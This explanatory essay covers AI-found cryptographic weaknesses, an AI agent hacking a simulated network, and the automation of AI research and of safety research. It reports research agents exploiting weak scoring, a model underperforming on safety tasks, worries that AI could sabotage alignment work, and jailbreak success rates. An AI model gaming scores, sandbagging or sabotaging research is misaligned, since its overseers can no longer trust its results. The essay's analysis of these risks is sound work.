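The news that somebody has found a weakness is therefore not enough to judge the danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two examples, neither of which affected any system in use. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also improved an attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data when both sides share a key. According to Human Progress' *AI Model Finds New Flaws in Weakened Encryption*, the improved attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones.

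The two results also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. If an attack is still too slow to run after a speed-up, outsiders have to check a mathematical proof instead, which takes expertise even with the proof assistant Lean.

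### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Governments had been preparing to replace these ciphers for a different reason. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves. No such machine exists yet, but NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines for the switch as late as 2035, as *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

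On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack would need a quantum computer and an astronomical amount of computation, and it does not improve on known attacks that use ordinary computers. Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

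Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, revealed that AI companies had privately reported a separate problem with ciphers already in use. It urged the operators of national security systems to switch to the new standards faster. In a statement with two other US bodies, it said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch.

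Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. Each had discovered independently, in tests of models it had not released, that part of the cryptography used online is weaker than experts had believed. The companies traced the problem to the mathematics itself and said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They also said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They named no ciphers and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

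Officials tried to sound both urgent and reassuring. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official saying people "don't need to hoard food". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the undisclosed finding but saw no immediate threat, and its chief executive recommended a measured approach for most users. The announcement still caused a sharp fall in Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, although no attack was known.

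Outsiders had to guess at what was being kept secret, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of their reactions. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might be fine for now. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no progress on quantum ones. These are good inferences, but nobody with access to the findings has confirmed them.

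It is also unclear how close anyone is to a practical attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) interprets the statement as suggesting that AI is not close to completely breaking any modern cipher. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts could be right if the attack works in principle but the computing power it needs is too expensive today. In that case, computing power is the barrier, as uranium was for the atomic bomb, but this barrier will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

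### Whether to slow the research

According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anonymous sources said Anthropic had held back since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that all of them complied. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding.

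VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. This is a reasonable argument for a pause, because no one can steal a method that hasn't been developed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

The best-known opponent of slowing the research is Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust ciphers that have survived attacks, so less research would give them less reason to trust the replacements. No one can assume, either, that the mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.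 Goldwasser also hopes that AI will help prove fundamental limits on how easily a cipher can be broken. A proof like the one for matrix multiplication, but far stronger, could establish security that is now only assumed. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers without such an interest would accept the argument that ciphers need to be tested by attack.

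Her claim that a slowdown won't stop adversaries is weaker, because even a temporary delay can be useful, though it would have to last long enough for defenders to switch. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If rivals kept working throughout, a two-month pause would use up two thirds of that lead, while the federal switch may take until 2030.

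Szilard's secrecy was useful in 1940 because rivals still had years of engineering ahead. Here everyone already knows that a weakness exists, and two companies found it independently. Withholding the method still makes sense, since doing so hardly hinders defenders. Stopping the research is harder to justify, because researchers could use the same models to find out whether the new standards are sound before everyone depends on them. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing them.

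### An AI agent in a simulated company network

A hacker can often get data without breaking a cipher, by entering a computer that holds the data in readable form. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of this ability on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger security than an earlier network that no model had beaten until Claude Mythos Preview did in April, and the institute did not deliberately leave a way in.

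Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, but the test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In a real company, staff might notice an intruder within five hours. But many organisations have weaker security than Zero Energy and nobody on duty at night.

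Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, also found large gains. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

Members of the public can't simply switch the safeguards off. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. But getting a single answer is much easier than getting a model to carry out a five-hour attack, and OpenAI can block users who keep trying.

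### A flaw in software that many websites share

Defenders also depend on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose researchers using an AI model find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and report it privately to its developers. The developers can write a fix before anyone else knows about the flaw. But once they release it, attackers know there is a flaw to find, and every site that uses PHP is at risk until its owner installs the fix.

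AI could help the developers write and test the fix faster, and help attackers work out sooner how to use the flaw. Website owners may be the slowest to install the fix, because many small sites have nobody who watches for updates.

A flaw like this would also affect far more systems than a mistake in an accounting program, which threatens only that program's users. A mistake in a language like PHP can threaten much of the web at once, almost as a broken cipher would.

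### Replacing a standard and patching a program

| | Weakness in a cipher | Flaw in a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning time | Months, if the finder reports it; perhaps none if a hostile state finds it | Perhaps only days once word gets out |
| Breadth of damage | Every system that relies on the cipher, including old recordings of its traffic | Every unpatched copy of the program |
| Who could repeat it | For now, probably a few laboratories with unreleased models; many more if the method became public and cheap | Many skilled attackers, with or without AI |
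| Repair | Agree on a new standard, then replace the cipher everywhere | Write a fix, then install it on each copy |

Developers can sometimes write a software patch in hours and distribute it automatically. Replacing a cipher takes years, because both ends of a connection must support the new one, and many organisations do not know where they use the old one. The NSA therefore advises operators to begin by making an inventory. It also advises them to deal with equipment they cannot update, which hinders both patching and cipher replacement.

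A new cipher also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this danger. If data must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old cipher in z years, the data is at risk whenever

x + y > z.

If a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years and it finishes switching to a new cipher in 2030, the old cipher must remain secure until about 2040. Reading a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so the ministry might never learn that the cipher had been broken.

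The cipher problem is much easier to deal with because replacements based on different mathematics, developed in response to the threat from quantum computers, were ready two years before the warning. Software has no equivalent, since fixing one program does not fix the next. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The same companies thought that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Astra found two unknown flaws by itself in one evaluation. Defenders could use the same skill to fix programs before attackers exploit them, although faster reporting of flaws also means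 more patches to install.

### Which danger is nearer

Automated engineering is still the more immediate danger of the two. AI agents can already break into a well-secured test network, and one successful run cost about $50 in computing, while nobody has reported an attack that uses the new weaknesses in encryption. But the gap between the two dangers is much smaller than the simple thesis predicts, because AI systems made both advances within months of each other.

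The thesis also assumes that people have time to respond to a discovery while others turn it into something usable. Turning fission into a bomb took years and huge factories. A practical method for breaking a cipher would need only a program and enough computing power, and could then be used to read encrypted messages recorded years earlier. People would therefore need most of their warning before anyone discovered such a method.

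Defenders had that warning for encryption. They knew which ciphers mattered and what a failure would expose, so they could build replacements without knowing how the old ones would fail. With software, they know the general types of mistakes programmers make, but not where a particular flaw is until somebody finds it.

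## Automating AI research itself

AI now helps do the kind of research that produced the models that broke into Zero Energy, and AI companies hand their models more of this work each year. Unlike a propeller or a protein, a better model can then do better research. Recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems designing and developing their own successors without people. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

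AI researchers try variations and measure the results, much as Durand and Lesley did with propellers. They know exactly what arithmetic a neural network performs, but they can't predict from theory which changes to its structure or training will improve it. Testing an idea on a tiny model can take minutes, but finding out whether it helps a large one can take months and a great deal of computing.

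### Engineering and judgement

AI research involves both engineering, which includes writing code, running experiments and making them faster, and judgement, which includes choosing questions, reading results and forming new concepts. Engineers usually know at once whether they have succeeded, because the program either runs or crashes, while researchers may not learn for a year whether a question was worth asking. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

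*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work much more finely. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a US database of jobs and tasks. Its closest entry to an AI researcher begins with solving problems "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers running things, such as watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service for users stable. Epoch's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction while a person makes the decisions.

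Epoch tried to list separately the tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, so readers can use the list to see which part of the job a new benchmark covers. The ratings don't convert directly into a percentage of research automated, because some tasks take an hour a month and others take most of the week. Epoch also calls the ratings subjective and notes that AI systems might make progress by methods very unlike current human research.

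There is strong evidence that AI does much of the engineering. Ortiz's *Recursive R&D Atlas* repeats Anthropic's May 2026 figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the production code the company merges. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The amount of code overstates the gain, since AI-written code is often longer and people now write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand.

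Models also work for much longer without help. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In 2022 the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By early 2026 the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take about 12 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

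There is less evidence on research judgement, and it suggests that AI is weaker there. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the speed-up it got from Claude Mythos Preview was mostly in carrying out engineering and much less in research judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference more directly by giving AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not have seen in training. The agents did all the engineering unaided but fell short on the open-ended research. The study used only two papers and came out before GPT-6 Astra. In October Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

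### The bottleneck formula

How much does it help to speed up only part of the work? Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

This is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Take a ten-day project with seven days of engineering and three of judgement, so that s = 0.7. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast, the seven days shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 days:

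1 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7.

If the engineering took no time at all, the three days of judgement would remain, and the speed-up would be 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

| Share of work sped up | Speed-up if k = 10 | Speed-up if k is unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is fast at coding, extending it to more of the work matters much more than making it even faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which Kirgis's team discusses its study, uses this principle to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in some tasks could have little effect on the pace of progress. Scientists in other fields already report something similar. Those surveyed for Codreanu, Imas and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026) said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported growing backlogs of untested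 hypotheses.

The formula is based on a fixed list of tasks, but when engineering takes little time, researchers can change the list by running more experiments in place of careful judgement. Suppose that an experienced researcher picks ideas that work one time in five, while an AI system picks ideas that work one time in twenty. The system needs 20 experiments per success instead of five. If it also sets up and runs experiments ten times as fast, its 20 experiments take as long as two of the researcher's, so it reaches a success sooner despite its worse judgement.

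But it needs four times as many experiments, and so roughly four times as much computing power for each success. Faster coding doesn't shorten a training run that has to occupy thousands of chips for a month. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough model in which the pace of AI research grows as

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster the researchers work and C is how many times more computing power they have. With L = 2.7 and no extra computing, the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.7. Unlike the bottleneck formula, this one has no ceiling. Researchers who worked 100 times as fast would speed up progress about 13-fold with the same chips.

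Nobody has good evidence about which formula is closer to the truth, though the answer matters enormously. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They find that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and recommend experiments to collect better data. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* names three more things that could slow rapid progress: good ideas may become harder to find, each new model has to be trained from scratch, and the experiments that reveal better algorithms may be too expensive. It concludes that none of these is decisive.

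### Writing papers and raising scores

The best-known attempt to automate the whole research process is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners. They released the first version in 2024 and described the system in *Nature* in 2026. It proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, which an automated reviewer scores. The first version started from code that people had prepared and produced a paper for about $15. A later version doesn't need that code, and explores a tree of experiments, repairing the ones that fail and extending the most promising.

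With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the later version's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. They gave one paper, which reported that a training method had not worked, an average score of 6.33 out of 10. The score was enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew the paper as planned. This was a milestone, but workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and people had picked the three from a larger batch.

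Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the first version independently. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and it labelled well-known techniques as novel. Today's agents would probably avoid most of the coding errors. But recognising that an idea is old, or not worth a paper, takes judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues suggest has improved less.

In other systems, people choose the question and the AI works only to improve a score, as AlphaEvolve did with matrix multiplication. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system built from ordinary coding agents. A person supplies the problem and a program that scores solutions. One agent sets up the software and tests the scoring. Another then reads the best earlier solutions, searches the web and writes several hypotheses. Separate agents work on these in parallel without seeing one another's solutions,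 which keeps them from all settling on the same idea too early. The system ranks the results and starts another round.

| Task | Best earlier result | EurekAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.635986 | 2.635999 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380870 |
| An inequality in analysis (lower is better) | 1.502863 | 1.502861 |
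| Time for one calculation on a graphics chip, in microseconds | 2,096 | 2,005 |
| Score on a set of machine-learning contests | 71.43% | 85.71% |

These are new records. The circle packing cost less than $11 in language-model use, but it improved on the previous record by about 0.0005%. The program for the graphics chip is a more useful result, running 4% faster than the best one written by a person. The two contest scores are consistent with five and six successes out of seven, which would mean EurekAgent led by a single contest.

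Much of the design is meant to stop the agents from cheating. The scoring program runs where they can't read or change it, and the system blocks them from editing the official results. Xin and colleagues cite earlier cases in which research agents exploited weak scoring or contaminated their evidence. Even a hidden score can mislead if an agent submits often enough to learn its quirks.

Agents like these find real but mostly small improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had agents improve the training of a small language model. Helpful changes included new values for constants in the training method and even a different random seed, which can raise a score by luck and so offers no insight into training. Karpathy wrote that the adjustments were real but not "novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", and found the agents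 "cagey" about open-ended ideas. Deeper improvements, such as the training method Muon, came from people.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

Small improvements can still add up. The best attempt to measure their total comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

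Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. If the bottleneck formula holds, AI must have sped up at least 41% (1 − 1/1.7) of all the work, where the total includes the time experiments take to run.

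Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so a company could get much faster at improving those scores but only a little faster at improving everything else.

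### Where companies draw the line

The three largest AI companies have each published a document that sets levels of AI research ability at which they say they will need stronger safeguards. The companies revise these documents, so the table gives the version of each.

| Document | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | As useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer would be as an assistant | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
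| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | "Dramatic acceleration", about two years of progress in one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |

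OpenAI's definitions are based on the assumption that AI will automate engineering first. They place a research engineer at the "High" level and a research scientist at "Critical", the level at which OpenAI expects recursive self-improvement. An AI system with mediocre judgement could fit neither description and still make progress several times faster by running a very large number of experiments. OpenAI's alternative test, based on the pace of progress, is meant to detect such a system, but only after months of very fast progress.

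The tests also differ in how much faster research must become. OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's a doubling, so research as fast as METR estimates would be close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially".

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 but still treats a doubling as the test of dramatic acceleration, and observers now disagree about whether it has passed that test. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that the true speed-up might be above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya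 Cotra as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey. In its review, METR added that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

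A threshold of exactly two is hard to enforce when the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared progress with 2018 to 2024, OpenAI's framework uses 2024, and METR measured from March 2024. A company that wants to keep developing could choose a baseline that keeps it under the threshold.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has separate milestones for coding and research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the coding milestone, Automated Coder, as the point when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The research milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, is the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human team in the world without any AI.

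AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

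Then METR published its estimate. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
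| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on the same data from one company. The full model gave the earliest date, but in August even its most aggressive version put less than a 4% chance on a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A model that missed by so much may also be wrong about what comes next, in either direction, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why it failed. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, the low end of what METR considers plausible, there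 is little to explain, because AI's share would be a speed-up of about 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

The group's record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an estimate later revised to 75%. But if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

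Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That is probably a broader milestone than automating AI research, so the two sides are closer than the dates suggest. Erdil's timeline has also shortened. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil's side expected AGI, or human-level AI, to take another three decades.

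Patel, the interviewer, changed sides during the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because AI has progressed in fields where a computer can check the answers. It is debatable how far mathematics is a guide to AI research, because Lean can check a model's proof within minutes, while a benchmark score only shows that a network does better on that benchmark. When a reader objected that AI was achieving nothing like this in an ordinary job, Patel (2026) agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's systems can't simply take over white-collar work.

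### Is research taste the last barrier?

Many forecasts treat research taste as what remains to be automated once AI can do all the coding. It will probably be slow to automate, because a researcher chooses only a few dozen major projects in a career and often waits a year for the outcome, which leaves little data for a model to learn from. Small experiments don't fully make up for this, because changes that improve a small network often do nothing for a large one. Jack Clark, who is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, wrote in Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing paradigm-shifting insights.

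The results in mathematics suggest the opposite. Nobody told OpenAI's model to connect matrix multiplication with networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, and finding that connection must have taken something like taste. But OpenAI's model started from a precise question, and Kirgis's agents struggled with open-ended research. Once adjusted to fit METR's estimate, the AI Futures Project's model typically puts the taste of AI in September 2026 level with that of a median human researcher. Nobody has measured this level of taste. It is the value required for the model to explain the speed-up.

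Taste could also come to matter less before AI acquires it. In the example with 20 experiments per success, the AI system never learned to choose experiments well, but it still made progress faster than the researcher. This approach depends on how much computing power is available, so computing power is more likely than taste to be the final barrier. Even a system with perfect taste would have to wait for its training runs to finish, and people would still have to decide whether to trust the result.

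Taste is probably the weakest part of automated AI research at present, but there is little reason to expect it to improve last. Needing people for that part would not by itself make a company slow. Clark thinks that even if only the engineering improves, firms that use AI will move faster and need less labour.

### Safety research that is hard to score

If AI speeds up research that is easy to score, it may make models more capable faster than it makes them safe. Capability researchers can usually measure progress by a benchmark score or the cost of training. Some safety research can be measured too. For example, a team that builds a monitor for AI agents can plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. But other safety questions are conceptual, such as whether a method that keeps today's models honest would still work on a model clever enough to recognise every test. The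 decisive experiment would be to deploy that model, so researchers can't settle the question by experiment beforehand.

The bottleneck formula shows how large the gap could become. If AI makes 90% of capability research ten times as fast, but only 50% of safety research, then capability research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times, a ratio of nearly three. These shares are invented, but any similar difference between them would have a similar effect.

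The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* discusses using AI to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it. Work that aims to raise a numerical score is the easiest to evaluate, followed by ordinary experimental science. Conceptual work is the hardest, because neither experiments nor formal proofs settle who is right, and experts disagree even about what good work looks like.

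Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful about the experimental part, which resembles other machine-learning research and which AI could do in large quantities. The results could help with the conceptual part, for example by showing researchers how to detect when a model is deceiving them or how to use AI systems to criticise one another's arguments. Besides the difficulty of evaluation, Carlsmith is equally worried that the AI systems might sabotage the research or hold back effort, and that companies might not give it enough time or money.

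Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that people could hand alignment research to AI because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. This is true of a proof in Lean and of a monitor tested on planted attacks. It is least true of the conceptual arguments that are in dispute.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was more pessimistic in January 2025. He thought the most likely failure was unintentional: an AI system produces safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, a company in a hurry accepts it, and the mistake is discovered only in a much more powerful model. Carlsmith's experiments on deception would not catch an unintentional mistake, although AI critics might.

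Capability research and safety research both need concepts, but a shortage of good judgement would probably slow safety research more. A company can make a model more capable by trial and error without understanding why a change works, just as Newcomen could build engines without a theory of heat. A failed capability experiment wastes some computing power, but a safety method for a very powerful model may have to work the first time, which leaves far less room for trial and error.

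A company could also give safety research a larger share of its AI agents. That would help most with experimental work, where more agents mean more results. It would help less with conceptual work if the scarce resource is people who can tell a sound argument from a plausible one. The agents would also have to try as hard on safety as on other tasks. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that lacks skill at such tasks will probably improve with training, but people who can't evaluate the work themselves would have trouble distinguishing it from a model that is holding back.

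## Molecular nanotechnology designed from known physics

An AI system that outdid every human researcher might not need to discover new laws of nature, because known physics allows far more than people have built. Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics what could be built with tools that do not exist yet. If such a system could do this reliably and needed only a few experiments to build the result, it might develop a very powerful technology before anyone could react.

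### Spaceflight on paper in 1903

Rockets are the usual example of success. *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (Tsiolkovskiy, 1903) showed how people could reach space when balloons could carry instruments no higher than 22 kilometres. Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy was a schoolteacher in a small Russian town and never experimented with rockets.

Tsiolkovskiy first ruled out the cannon. To fire a shell to an altitude of 300 kilometres, a gun 300 metres long has to give it, within the barrel, all the speed that gravity will take 300 kilometres to remove. The gun must therefore accelerate the shell about a thousand times as hard as gravity does, and everything inside the shell will weigh 1,001 times as much as usual.

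A rocket can accelerate gently because it burns fuel for minutes. Each bit of gas that it throws backwards at speed v pushes the rest forwards, and the rocket gets lighter as it burns. Adding up all the pushes gives

ΔV = v ln(M₀/M₁), or M₀/M₁ = e^(ΔV/v),

where ΔV is the speed gained, M₀ the rocket's mass when full and M₁ its mass when empty. Low orbit requires about 7.8 kilometres per second, and gravity and air resistance on the way up cost roughly another 1.6, which makes 9.4 in all.

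Tsiolkovskiy needed only a chemistry book to find the exhaust speed, v, for hydrogen and oxygen. Burning them releases about 16.2 million joules per kilogram. If all of that energy became motion, ½v² would equal 16.2 million, so v would be about 5,700 metres per second.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (m/s) | Mass ratio M₀/M₁ for orbit | Share left for everything but propellant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
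| Hydrogen and oxygen, as calculated in 1903 | 5,700 | 5.2 | 19% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, good modern engine | 4,400 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Modern solid fuel | 2,400 | 50 | 2% |
| Gunpowder | about 800 | about 130,000 | 0.0008% |

NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* assumes a slower exhaust for hydrogen and oxygen and gets a ratio of about 10. These hydrogen ratios are all hard to achieve but plausible, because a metal tank can hold many times its own weight in liquid. With gunpowder, each tonne of rocket would need about 130,000 tonnes of powder, and nobody could build a container light enough to hold that much.

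The exhaust speed in the solid-fuel row is that of a present-day booster and comes from Fourmilab's *Rocket Science*. A single-stage rocket cannot realistically have a mass ratio of 50, but a multistage rocket can drop its empty casings on the way up. Rockets using only solid fuel have put satellites into orbit since 1961. Tsiolkovskiy rejected solid fuels, and he was right about gunpowder, but he underestimated the fuels chemists would later make.

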